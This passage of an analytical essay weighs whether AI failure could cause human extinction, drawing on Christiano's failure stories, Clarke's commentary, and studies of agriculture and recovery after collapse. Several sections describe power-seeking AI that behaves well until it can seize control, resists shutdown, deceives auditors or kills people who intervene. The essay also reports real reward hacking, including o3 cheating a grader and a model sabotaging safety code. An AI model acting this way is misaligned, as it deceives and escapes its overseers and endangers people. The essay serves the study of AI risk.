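Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how a danger could kill the people who survive its first effects. To kill everyone directly, it must reach everyone. They dismiss the possibility that this could happen by chance, and see three other ways. The danger could be present wherever people might live, like a poison throughout the atmosphere. People could carry it with them, as they carry a disease. Or somebody could search for survivors.

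In a non-violent failure, nothing hunts down survivors, so to cause extinction its side effects would have to cover the planet or travel with people. Effects that travel with people have trouble reaching isolated tribes, submarine crews and the occupants of disaster shelters. Most of the harms that people fear from a gradual loss of control fall well short of killing everyone. Lost wages, for instance, would not starve people who live off their own land, unless they also lost the land.

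Geography makes a single cause less likely to kill everyone. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 study of which parts of the world would best withstand a global catastrophe, finds no place that is resilient to every kind. Australia does well in the widest range of cases, and isolation and food self-sufficiency help in many of them. Islanders who escape a pandemic might still starve after a large volcanic eruption, so a combination of disasters could kill people who would have survived each one alone.

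A danger that leaves survivors can still cause extinction if it lasts. It might ruin the environment they depend on or take away an ability they need in the long run, such as adapting to new conditions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think losing such an ability could take hundreds or thousands of years to end the species. A birth rate that stayed below replacement would also act slowly, without killing anyone.

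Suppose again that 100 isolated groups survive, but that each now has a 2 percent chance of dying out every year. After a century, about 13 would remain. After three centuries, there would be a 79 percent chance that all had died out. This assumes that the groups never grow safer and never found new settlements. If they founded new settlements faster than old ones died out, they could survive indefinitely. To cause extinction, a lasting danger therefore has to keep suppressing recovery as well as cause losses.

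How long a disaster must last to kill everyone depends on how long people can wait it out. Some households and shelters have several years' worth of stored food, so losing one harvest worldwide would not kill everyone, but losing ten in a row might. The Sociable quotes RAND's warning that even a viable surviving population could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

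### Harm that stops too soon

Many of the harms an AI system might cause on its way to power would stop long before the last human died. For example, a system might disable telephone networks and airports so that nobody could organize to switch it off. Hospitals would run short of supplies, cities would lose their water, and perhaps a billion people would die. But the system would only need to stop people from coordinating, and their deaths would not help it further. Once the survivors could no longer threaten it, it would have no reason to disable anything else, and people who were never a threat, such as farmers in the hills, might be barely affected.

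The Existential Risk Observatory uses the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam to argue that an AI system could take over without having to kill most people. The bombing killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. The Observatory argues that after a takeover, the AI would have unlimited time to do whatever it wanted. But the example also shows that a takeover can leave almost everyone alive, so extinction would require some further process that continued after the surrender.

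Harms that depend on human activity also tend to shrink as the population falls. If a factory makes goods for people, or needs people to repair it, its pollution falls as its customers and mechanics die, so the survivors might be exposed to less pollution than those it killed. The pollution would continue regardless of how many people were left only if machines ran the factory, maintained it and used what it made.

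## Whether survivors of an AI-caused collapse could rebuild

A society that cannot function without automated systems could collapse if many of them failed at once. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Most of the essay is about how people lose control beforehand, but he also sketches how the breakdown might unfold.

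The collapse begins with a local shock, such as a natural disaster, a cyberattack or a conflict between states. A few automated systems respond badly because the situation is unlike their training data. Suppose a flood closes a large port. The software that schedules deliveries was not trained on a closed port and panic buying in the same week, so it sends lorries to the wrong cities. Supermarkets' ordering systems then receive unfamiliar sales figures, and order far too much of some goods and none of others. Factories stop for lack of parts, which throws off the electricity company's forecasts. Each failure moves conditions further from what the remaining systems were trained on, so more of them fail.

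Christiano expects widespread human failures to add to the damage, as people become frightened and their usual incentives break down. Beyond some point recovery becomes impossible, perhaps because restarting each system requires others that have also stopped. For example, a gas-fired power station needs gas, but the equipment that delivers the gas may need electricity. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand this unless they had already made a large and possibly expensive effort to depend less on machines.

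Some of the failures in Christiano's account are deliberate. Certain systems have been seeking influence all along, and have behaved well because that was the best way to get it. Once society can no longer recover from a breakdown, they have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from continuing to behave well. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one to serve as a warning.

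Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures that spread from failures that share a cause. If a thousand water companies used the same AI model, one flaw could stop them all at once, even if no company's failure caused another's. Separating their networks would keep a failure from spreading but wouldn't fix the shared flaw. Staff who could still work the valves by hand would help in both cases.

### From the power cut to the harvest

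Much of the harm to people would come from the loss of electricity. Pumps would stop supplying water to cities, and filling stations could not pump fuel, so lorries would stop delivering food. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* presents a model that links the grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, which the researchers tested against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. The study concludes that famine could follow if most of the continental United States lost power and took a year to recover.

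Other researchers have studied what would happen to farming if industry stopped everywhere, usually because of a solar storm or a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Either could destroy large transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to make even in normal times. An automation failure might leave the transformers intact, so survivors could restart the grid much sooner if somebody still knew how. These studies are therefore closer to a worst case for an AI failure than to a forecast of one.

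In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how losing industrial inputs would affect yields of four crops that supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. They fitted a statistical model to present-day yields around the world, using each area's climate, soil, fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, and then cut the industrial inputs. In the first year of the scenario, farmers still have diesel for their tractors, but leftover stocks cover only about 12 percent of a normal year's nitrogen fertilizer. From the second year they have no tractors, factory-made fertilizer or pesticides, and rely on draught cattle and manure.

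| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses reach 75 percent in parts of central Europe but average about 26 percent in Africa, where many farmers use few industrial inputs. Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger, because they had no usable data on seeds or farmers' knowledge. Most maize, for instance, grows from hybrid seed that specialist companies produce for one very good harvest. Seed saved from that harvest may do badly, and there may not be enough traditional seed to plant all of today's cropland.

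In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed lower yields but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They estimated that yields without industry would be about 60 percent below today's, based on historical harvests such as American wheat in 1860 and Japanese rice in 1870. They calculated that this could still meet 115 percent of human food needs if people halved the waste after harvest and stopped using edible crops for animal feed and biofuel. The world population was then about 7.4 billion, so this would have fed about 8.5 billion people, slightly more than are alive now. With the same savings, a harvest 48 percent smaller than today's would meet about 150 percent of needs.

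Without industry, much of the food would be grown far from the people who need it. Cole and colleagues estimate that Europe's harvest would supply 1,300 kilocalories per person per day and Africa's 1,800, compared with 5,500 in North America. They propose moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America. *Non food needs if industry is disabled* concludes that ships refitted with sails could carry people to the food, and that nearly everyone could have water and heating in the short and medium term.

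If instead nobody moved and no food crossed an ocean, the same figures imply too little food for about 440 million people but enough for the other 7 billion, provided each continent shared its harvest fairly. Billions could still die, because in practice people would hoard food, and stores are small. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that countries might ban exports out of fear and so cause hunger even where enough food existed. Cole and colleagues estimate that stores would last about four months worldwide, and less than two in Africa, so a failure just before planting could be much deadlier than one just after harvest.

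The loss of industry still wouldn't kill all the survivors. *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) examines a far harsher case, in which smoke also blocks much of the sunlight. It finds that farmers with draught animals could produce enough food for more than half of the world's population by the fourth year. A failure of automation alone would not change the sunlight or the growing season.

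### Survivors without modern systems

Whether survivors could stay alive after supplies ran out depends partly on their skills. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez considers a collapse in which nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems fail for more than six months. She expects leftover goods to keep some survivors alive for between one and ten years, which she calls the grace period. People who don't know how to farm or fish would have that long to learn.

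The precedents are discouraging. When the Franklin expedition was stranded in the Arctic, more than 100 men died because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. European explorers also died in much milder places, including Florida, because they did not know how to live there. These men were fit and well equipped, so most city dwellers would probably do worse.

But the explorers were strangers in those places, whereas many survivors of a collapse would be farming land they already knew. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who mostly grow food for their own families. Even if half of humanity died and only a tenth of the surviving subsistence farmers could carry on, more than 50 million people would still have the skills and resources to feed themselves. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors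 falls below a threshold somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, before allowing for damage to infrastructure or the climate. These are rough judgements, because she spent only five to ten hours studying how people would survive without food, water and power systems. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred for the loss of those systems to threaten the species.

### A second industrial revolution

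In *How long until recovery after collapse*, Florian Jehn uses archaeological and historical records to estimate how long survivors would need to rebuild an industrial society. He allows roughly 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to established farming, another 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 more to industrialize. With the uncertainties included, the total is between 3,400 and 8,500 years. Survivors who kept their fields and villages could skip most of that. China moved most of its agricultural workforce into other jobs in about 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialized, and Jehn expects survivors to need closer to the full 500 years.

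He is much less sure that the last step would happen. Complex societies arose independently in several parts of the world, but industry arose once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why. Survivors would have some advantages over the British, because they would know that engines and vaccines were possible and would have broken engines to take apart. A Happier World, a video channel, makes a similar point in its summary of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. If 99 percent of people died, the world would have about as many inhabitants as in 2500 BC, but with today's libraries and many of today's tools. The channel also mentions Hiroshima, whose population recovered within a decade of the atomic bomb. That is weaker evidence, because the rest of Japan could help Hiroshima, and no undamaged country would be left to help after a global collapse.

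Fuel is the most disputed obstacle. Jehn and A Happier World both think that people have already burned much of the coal that was easy to reach, which would make a second industrial revolution harder. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues instead that abandoned mines would give survivors easier access to coal than anyone had in the eighteenth century, and that iron is easier to take from old railings than to smelt from ore. He seems right about metals, because using iron doesn't destroy it, and a city's ruins would contain more than a small population could need. But burned coal is gone, and abandoned mines can flood. Survivors would have substitutes for some purposes. ALLFED reports that researchers published a study in March 2025 on generating electricity from wood gas with modified cars. This might power a clinic's lights, but it would fall far short of running a steelworks, so scarce coal could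 delay industry for a long time without making it impossible.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates repeated collapses. In its model, a civilization uses up a fixed amount of its resources every year. It collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and then restarts with a fraction of its original stock. Over 1,000 years, the share of time in which civilization was active ranged from about 38 to 100 percent across ten imagined futures. The results depended most on how fast people used resources and what fraction they recovered after a collapse.

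In one of the ten futures, a civilization starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After 100 dormant years it restarts with 10 percent of its original stock, or 60 units, which lasts only 24 years before the next collapse. If it recovered 20 percent instead, each later period of activity would last 48 years, and the civilization would be active for about 48 percent of the millennium instead of 38 percent. The simulation illustrates how survivors could rebuild several times but collapse again each time. It cannot show whether a civilization would recover, because every collapse in the model ends after a set delay. Blanco and colleagues also chose most of their figures to fit the imagined futures rather than from observation.

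Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a collapse is unlikely to end in extinction or be unrecoverable, though he doesn't rule out either. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. A society that regained its technology under a hereditary dictatorship might still have a worse future than ours.

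### What deskilling would add

These estimates mostly assume that survivors would have the skills people have today. A Happier World, for instance, is encouraged by the chance that some survivors would be aircraft engineers or organic chemists. That chance would fall if people had spent decades leaving such work to AI. For example, if the last operators who could run a power station without AI retired at 65 in 2045 and the collapse came in 2070, they would be 90 by then.

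Manuals would help only up to a point. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips exists only in engineers' minds and is passed on through apprenticeship and experience. Other organizations have found it hard to copy. Much ordinary industrial work, such as welding, may also be hard to learn from a book, though less so. Deskilling could therefore mean that survivors need a long period of trial and error to restart a working factory, and its equipment would rust in the meantime.

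Losing skills to AI would be less of a threat to survival itself. Most people in rich countries lost the ability to farm by hand long before modern AI, and Cole and colleagues already treat this as a disadvantage for survivors. Subsistence farmers would lose the skill only if automation reached them too. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that farmers on small farms that still use traditional methods could teach everyone else.

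AI might also preserve some of the knowledge people lost by relying on it. Survivors could learn how to purify water or repair a pump from a model downloaded to a solar-powered laptop, for as long as the laptop lasted. Even without a laptop, survivors relearning metalworking from textbooks would be far ahead of the people who invented it. Deskilling makes a slow recovery more likely, but the collapse would be permanent only if something else kept survivors from relearning.

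### If the machines stop too

A collapse is easier to recover from if it also destroys the AI systems that caused it. AI Impacts points out that these systems run on chips that last about five to seven years and on electricity from a grid that people maintain. Replacement chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each stage. If the engineers died or went home to grow food, the data centres would stop soon afterwards. The survivors would then be free of the AI systems, and their prospects would be roughly those that Jehn and Rodriguez describe, with some allowance for lost skills. They would still need to be careful about what they rebuilt, because somebody could restart any copies of the failed systems that survived on disks.

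AI Impacts uses the same facts to argue against a familiar scenario in which an AI system suddenly kills everyone. A system that still needed human labour would doom itself by doing so. It might believe that it could run the grid and the chip factories alone, but unless it had tested this, it would be risking its survival on that belief. Tests would be hard to hide, because people can more easily notice an AI system running a chip factory than detect that it is lying about its aims. The system could instead persuade or force the necessary workers to cooperate, but there are many of them, spread across the world.

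The argument applies only to systems with long-term goals, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because a system without them might not care whether it survived. One reader objected that AI Impacts had overlooked obvious partial solutions because it had not seriously imagined trying to solve these problems as the system. A system could, for example, stockpile chips or run fewer of them while it learned to make more. It would then need people for less time, but it would still need them until its machines could do the work. The protection is therefore temporary and weakens as robots learn to do more jobs.

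AI's dependence on people is also a problem for Christiano's cascade. In his scenario, influence-seeking systems turn on society because they expect to have more control after the catastrophe, but a catastrophe that starved their technicians would shut them down too. They would do better to keep the breakdown small, or to wait until they could maintain themselves. An accidental cascade would not depend on this calculation, so it could happen much earlier, while AI still needed people. This suggests that the early failures would be the ones that left survivors free to rebuild.

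### If AI systems keep running

Christiano thinks his scenario differs from an ordinary disaster mainly because powerful, influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them. Suppose these systems control a few self-sufficient industrial regions, with their own mines, power stations and chip factories. The survivors outside might farm well and have large families, so the collapse itself would not put them in danger of extinction. But they would be trying to industrialize next to much more capable systems that were already using the best mines and ports. If the survivors built anything that threatened the systems' position, the systems could outbid them for materials or cut off their electricity.

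Material recovery might even be quicker in such a world. AI systems that needed a working grid would have reason to repair it, and they might restore electricity and clean water to nearby towns within a few years instead of a few centuries. But the residents might have no say over who received electricity or what it was used for, and if that never changed, they would be permanently disempowered.

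Survivors would have more bargaining power if the systems still needed their labour. Electricians who maintain a data centre could threaten to stop work, and the system could not replace them quickly if few others had their skills. It would have a reason to feed and protect them, but also to train robots or recruit less troublesome workers. It would not need 8 billion people, though, and its dependence on the electricians would give it no reason to help a fishing village on another continent. The villagers would have nothing to withhold if it decided to take their harbour.

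## Proxy-optimizing AI and "going out with a whimper"

The cascade of automation failures comes from the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In the first half, nothing breaks down. Factories keep running and most people get richer, at least for a while, but humans gradually lose the ability to steer society. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

### Getting what we can measure

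Christiano starts by observing that some goals are easier to pursue because people can quickly measure success. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages on voters like him and keep the ones that work. A friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants has to understand the question, because nobody can check the answer quickly enough for trial and error to work. It is likewise easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well, and easier to make an investor richer on paper than to give her more control over resources.

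Machine learning widens this gap. Developers train a system by letting it try a huge number of actions and reinforcing the ones that score well, which requires a way to score them. AI should therefore improve much faster at winning Bob's vote than at helping him think. This matters if human reasoning falls behind reasoning that trial and error has honed on simpler goals, even if human reasoning gets no worse.

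Institutions then adopt AI systems that pursue proxies, because they fall behind if they refuse. A reply in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* explains that this doesn't require competition to become fiercer. Organizations with easily measured goals already tend to outcompete the rest, and their advantage grows as those goals become easier to pursue. If AI can halve a hospital's waiting times but can't measure whether patients live better afterwards, a hospital that focuses on waiting times will look better to its funders.

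After a while, improving the proxies no longer gives people what they wanted. At first a company might raise its profits mostly by making better products, but Christiano expects that it would eventually do so mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Its shareholders might try to do some good with their money, but their advisers would find it easier to convince them that they had made a difference than to help them make one.

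Much of this already happens without AI. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* reviews examples from economics, academia, ecology and other fields, such as teachers who teach to the test. It notes that the failure is often only partial. Children taught this way still learn to read. Parents and employers can also notice that pupils with high marks can't write a letter, and press for a different exam.

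Christiano's argument depends on this kind of correction eventually failing. People patch the proxies for as long as they can understand what has gone wrong. When the systems become too complex for that, people train other AI systems to do the patching, which they must also score on something measurable, such as how few problems come to light. By then, millions of systems are pursuing simple goals, and together they resist any large reform.

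### Policing by reported crime

American police departments have tried a version of this with human staff. CompStat tracks crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, recounts that in one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough. Officers had left crimes out of the records or misreported them. They had also targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to raise their activity figures. Clarke thinks CompStat made cities much safer at first, but that the pressure to meet its targets may have left them less safe than they would have been without it.

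Suppose an AI system runs a city's police force, and the city scores it on reported crime, complaints and how safe residents say they feel. In the first year it sends patrols to the streets with the most burglaries, and both burglaries and reports fall. Once those gains run out, it learns that making the online crime report form longer also reduces reports. A newspaper notices that insurance claims for stolen bicycles haven't fallen, so the city adds insurance claims to the score. The system then gets a better score if victims find it harder to claim, and the city needs another measure to catch that.

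Each correction works only because somebody outside the system knows what happened. If the insurers and the newspaper also rely on AI systems that optimize proxies of their own, the city has no reliable source left. Christiano expects law enforcement to eventually create a false sense of security, hide its failures, suppress complaints, and coerce and manipulate citizens.

None of this requires the police to kill anyone. Murders are harder to leave out of the figures than bicycle thefts because bodies are hard to hide. A system scored on reported crime would therefore have a strong incentive to prevent murders. As long as people can check whether their neighbours are alive, even a crude proxy gives them some protection against mass death.

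### Gaming by current models

AI systems already exploit the gap between a measure and its purpose. When OpenAI trained language models to summarize text, it scored the summaries with a second model trained on human feedback. A system optimized for this score without constraint produced garbage, but it did very well when the researchers kept it close to a version they knew to be acceptable. Optimizing for a proxy can therefore improve results at first and ruin them if taken too far.

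More capable models still have this problem. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on a task to write a fast program. The model found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed and submitted it. When METR asked the model whether such behaviour matched what users intended, its answer was no.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave elsewhere and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour. The experiment suggests that gaming a measure can lead to worse conduct, but not that it always does.

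These cases support Christiano's claim that proxies diverge from the aims they stand for. They are weaker evidence that correction will fail, because in each case researchers could inspect the work and found the problem. Testing whether correction will fail would require systems whose work nobody could check independently.

### Where Christiano's story stops

Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, many people vaguely sense it, and large popular movements may push for reform, but they lack a clear target. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people disagree about whether the situation is bad, since living standards are rising and the systems' aims may look no worse than those of a corrupt official or a public company's shareholders.

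By the end of the story, humans have lost any real ability to influence society's direction. But society survives and has begun to "spread through the stars", with present-day human values as one weak force among many. Clarke notes that the story "does not envisage AI systems directly causing human extinction". The outcome can be an existential catastrophe in itself only if the loss of influence is permanent.

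Clarke sketches four ways life could turn out for people:

- They become far less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out, much as insect species do today.
- They are free of disease and ageing but have no real freedom, and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds.
- They keep some influence, and can use perhaps 1 percent of the resources that humanity could have had in space.
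- They live fairly worthwhile lives, because they corrected the proxies along the way and captured much of what they valued.

Clarke thinks that Christiano had something like the limited-influence future in mind, but doesn't see why it is the most likely. Only the slow decline ends in extinction, and Clarke gives no mechanism for it beyond the comparison with insects. Insects often die out because people have ploughed or paved over their habitat. A false crime figure doesn't destroy human habitat, so the account still lacks a physical cause of extinction.

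In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, allowing for the chance that people succeed. He thought the loss would be almost 100 percent if they definitely failed as badly as possible. Both figures are estimates of how much of the future's value would be lost, not of how many people would survive.

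### Why people might not recover control

Clarke describes five mechanisms that could stop people from reversing the process once AI does a very large share of the economy's work.

The first is short-term incentives. A police chief might know that the department's predictive software is biased but keep it because dropping it could raise reported crime and damage the chief's career. Every department might be better off if they all stopped using such software, but each does better by continuing. In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questions the example because, on reflection, people might prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with only human bias.

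Regulatory capture adds to the difficulty, since people who profit from proxy-driven systems will lobby to keep them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were considering new rules.

It would also be unclear whether anything was wrong. Defenders of the systems could point to rising incomes and falling crime, since those are the figures the systems are optimized to improve. Critics might have only a feeling that life could be better. AI-generated misinformation could make this worse by dividing people's attention until they could no longer act together, even if it convinced no one of a falsehood.

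Dependency and deskilling make it hard to stop using AI, even when people agree they should. Clarke imagines researchers discovering that electricity will eventually make the future worse than it could have been. Societies would look for ways to modify the grid, and some people would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would switch the power off. If AI had replaced most doctors and lawyers, and medical and law schools had closed to save money, people would also lack the skills to take the work back.

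The last mechanism is opposition from the AI systems, since attempts to shut them down or change their goals would lower their scores. How far they would go depends on their capabilities. A police system that minimizes complaints only until the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would gain nothing from a ten-year propaganda campaign. A more general system could divide its opponents, undermine their leaders or cut funding for research into better AI. Clarke thinks incentives, capture and ambiguity mostly explain why people would act too late, while dependency and opposition explain why the damage might then be permanent.

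Faster change could prompt people to act sooner, as it might have with climate change. But Clarke worries that if AI progress is very fast, the first clear warning would come too late, and that if it is very slow, people would ignore the warnings.

### The Māori precedent

Clarke's closest historical comparison is the British colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land. Each tribe had good reason to accept, because tribes with guns devastated rivals without them in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and most early contact was peaceful. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers.

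The Māori were collectively much worse off. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of New Zealand for the equivalent of about 225,000 New Zealand dollars today, and the land let them bring in more settlers. Once established, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it and fought the New Zealand Wars. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Clarke judges that Māori values have since been only one of many influences on it, and not an especially strong one.

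The comparison fits the early part of Christiano's story well. Each bargain made sense to the chief who accepted it, and by the time the result was clear, the Māori could no longer undo it. But the later history was violent, and the Māori lost much of their land to people who wanted it for themselves. They also survived as a people. This history is better evidence for a lasting loss of influence than for extinction, and it doesn't show whether the loss would have lasted if the other side hadn't been seeking power.

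Clarke's other precedents are less violent or less permanent. Farming may have made life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics and a poorer diet. But farming communities grew larger than their hunter-gatherer neighbours and displaced them, and after a few generations they had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering. Incentives, lobbying and doubt have delayed a response to climate change, but physical processes make the damage irreversible.

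### Does the whimper need power-seeking AI?

One critic of Clarke's argument contends that none of the five mechanisms meets both conditions needed to support Christiano's first story as a separate danger. A mechanism would have to be capable of causing an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and it would have to work even if the AI systems weren't seeking power.

Short-term incentives and ambiguity could delay a solution, but the critic sees no reason for them to get much worse over hundreds of years. On this view, people would eventually find a way around them. Regulatory capture puts bad people in charge of AI, which is a different problem from AI that pursues the wrong goals. Dependency isn't a lasting problem if people can still repair what they depend on. YouTube, for example, first recommended videos to maximize clicks, then changed its algorithm to learn from human feedback.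 The remaining obstacle is opposition from the AI systems, which is a form of power-seeking.

A reply concedes most of this. It agrees that the catastrophic versions of the story are a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent. Without power-seeking, AI's weakness at pursuing hard-to-measure goals would be a missed opportunity to govern better, comparable to the failures of the education system.

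The concession seems mostly right about permanence. The critic assumes that people remain able to recognize a fault and fix it, but Christiano's story is largely about how they lose that ability. YouTube's engineers could change its algorithm because they understood what it was doing and had the authority to do so. The history of farming also suggests that competition and dependency can keep people in a worse way of life for a very long time, though not necessarily forever.

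Power-seeking can also arise without a plan. Suppose a thousand companies use AI to maximize profits, and in ten of them the systems happen to make themselves harder to replace, perhaps by keeping records that no other software can read. If those ten companies lose less money when managers try to change suppliers, they will grow faster than the rest. After enough rounds of competition, most of the surviving systems will be hard to remove, even if none of them set out to gain power. Such market selection would make the two halves of Christiano's account somewhat harder to distinguish.

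Commenters on Clarke's post reach similar conclusions. Shah expects dependency and opposition to matter most. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, thinks companies and governments will have strong incentives to build general systems that plan far ahead, because of the large economic, political and military gains. She thinks these systems would benefit their owners at first but eventually destroy all human value.

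### The case that it is not an existential risk

*What failure looks like is not an existential risk* (2024) argues that both halves of Christiano's account together have less than a 0.1 percent chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. It mainly argues that many uncoordinated failures don't add up to one huge failure. Each system would run only a small part of the world, probably less than 1 percent, and none would be close to taking over by itself. The systems would have different goals, since an American advertising company and the Chinese military would use AI for different purposes. They would also enter service years apart, so people could learn from the early mistakes.

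The post predicts that if an AI-run factory used so much oxygen that people began to suffer, there would be a public outcry, lawsuits and new rules long before humanity was in danger of extinction. It also points out that isolated tribes in the Amazon and on remote islands would survive a breakdown of technology. It argues that a permanent dystopia is unlikely too, because maintaining one would require a great deal of coordination.

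After reading the responses, the post's author accepted that Christiano's readers had more powerful AI systems in mind, in positions such as chief executive or head of state. If these systems all worked together, they might cause extinction. The author still thought this unlikely, because if an AI chief executive let a factory consume too much oxygen, an AI journalist would have a great story and an AI policymaker would restrict the factory. But the author was less confident about giving an upper limit.

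One commenter put the chance of extinction at around 90 percent instead, because humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to. Another replied that public outcry would help only early on. Once people lost control of the media and government, AI systems would settle questions about oxygen among themselves, and human opinions would count only if some of those systems cared about them.

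The objection about timing is serious. AIs with different goals are less likely to conspire against humanity, but their actions can still have the same side effect. A steelmaker and a data-centre operator can be rivals and still both want more land and energy. The AI journalist might not help either. If its publisher scored it on subscriptions, it would write about the factory only while that attracted subscribers. Its articles would also protect people only if someone with the power to close the factory acted on them.

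But 90 percent is hard to justify from the fate of chimpanzees. Most live in a limited range of African forests, whereas people live on every continent, so something would still have to cause a planet-wide disaster.

### Proxies pursued without limit

In a comment on Clarke's post, Donald Hobson argues that most easily measured goals, if a system pursues them hard enough, lead to a world with no place for people. A law-enforcement system might begin by trying to reduce crime through education programmes and the removal of lead pollution. With much more advanced technology, it could get a better score by rewiring people's brains to make them perfectly law-abiding. Hobson sees no sharp line between these methods. The score improves at each step and does not show where the system should stop.

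Hobson also gives stranger examples. A weather-forecasting system might freeze the Earth because a frozen planet's weather is easy to predict, and a system that tries to prevent cancer might wipe out humanity because dead people don't get cancer. More generally, he claims that living humans are a very specific arrangement of matter, and that a world shaped by powerful AI would contain them only if some system were optimizing for it. He accepts that this describes the end of the process, and that people might be around for decades beforehand while things went wrong in the way Christiano describes.

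Not all of these endings would count as non-violent extinction. The cancer system's plan requires killing people, so it is violent. The law-abiding puppets would be biologically alive, though extinct by Greenblatt's definition if they had not consented to the rewiring. The frozen Earth is the clearest non-violent case, since the forecasts would be just as accurate if everyone had moved to another planet first.

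Whether optimizing a proxy favors human survival depends largely on the exact measure. A city with no inhabitants has no complaints and no reported crime, so a system that minimized either would get a perfect score if everyone died. A company scored on its number of paying customers would instead score zero. But it might still score well if software could open accounts and make payments, because it could then have billions of customers without any of them being people.

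Hobson also assumes that systems will keep optimizing after the gains have become tiny. Many real targets don't require this. A city could ask its police system to keep burglaries below a certain level at a fixed cost, and a system that had met that target would have little reason to reshape the planet. People can also keep a system close to methods they already accept, as OpenAI's researchers did with summaries. But a company that accepted such limits could lose customers to one that didn't, so the competition that spreads proxies would also pressure companies to loosen the limits.

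A simple model of a proxy and an optimizer cannot settle this. Kovarik (2024) asks what a model must include to inform an argument that AI might cause human extinction, and compares this with a dispute over whether a rocket will fail to land on the Moon. A model of the rocket that left out gravity would be no use to either side. Similarly, a model cannot show that people would be unable to resist or move if it already assumes they can't.

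### Christiano's 2021 story

Christiano returned to the subject in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), and this time people may die. The story begins with a boom in which AI runs factories, designs robots and manages investments. People soon can't follow how any of this works, so they judge it by results, such as their investments going up and American cities staying safe in war games.

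Early failures are easy to understand. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and hide the loss by corrupting the city's communications. People respond by penalizing any result they later find to be false, and by adding cameras, satellites and auditors to check other auditors. These measures work. When drones begin to steal, kidnap and extort, new rules and surveillance make their owners responsible, and people are safe again, although nobody fully understands the rules.

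For a time people can still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and people are enjoying beautiful new homes and better health. AI systems take over building and maintaining the sensors. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of hidden dangers, but a watchdog trained to find frightening stories can always produce one. Eventually nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones, and people stop listening.

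In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill any humans who try to intervene. Everything is now perfect by the machines' measures, while people are "either dead or totally disempowered". Christiano doesn't say which, or what might kill the people who don't resist.

In the 2019 ending, people lose influence gradually, and human values remain a weak force in the world. In the 2021 ending, the gradual loss leads to a sudden seizure of control, which is violent at least towards those who intervene. Until then, the system needs real cameras to show good news, which gives it a reason to keep the people in front of them alive. Afterwards it loses that reason, because it can use false images whether or not anyone is alive.

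Christiano doesn't present this story as his forecast. Compared with what he expects, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He guesses that the story is at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also says that society might be much less competent, with AI committing fraud and theft on a large scale until civilization collapses. The story is good evidence that a path from gamed measures to mass death is coherent, but much weaker evidence that it is likely.

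### From the whimper to extinction

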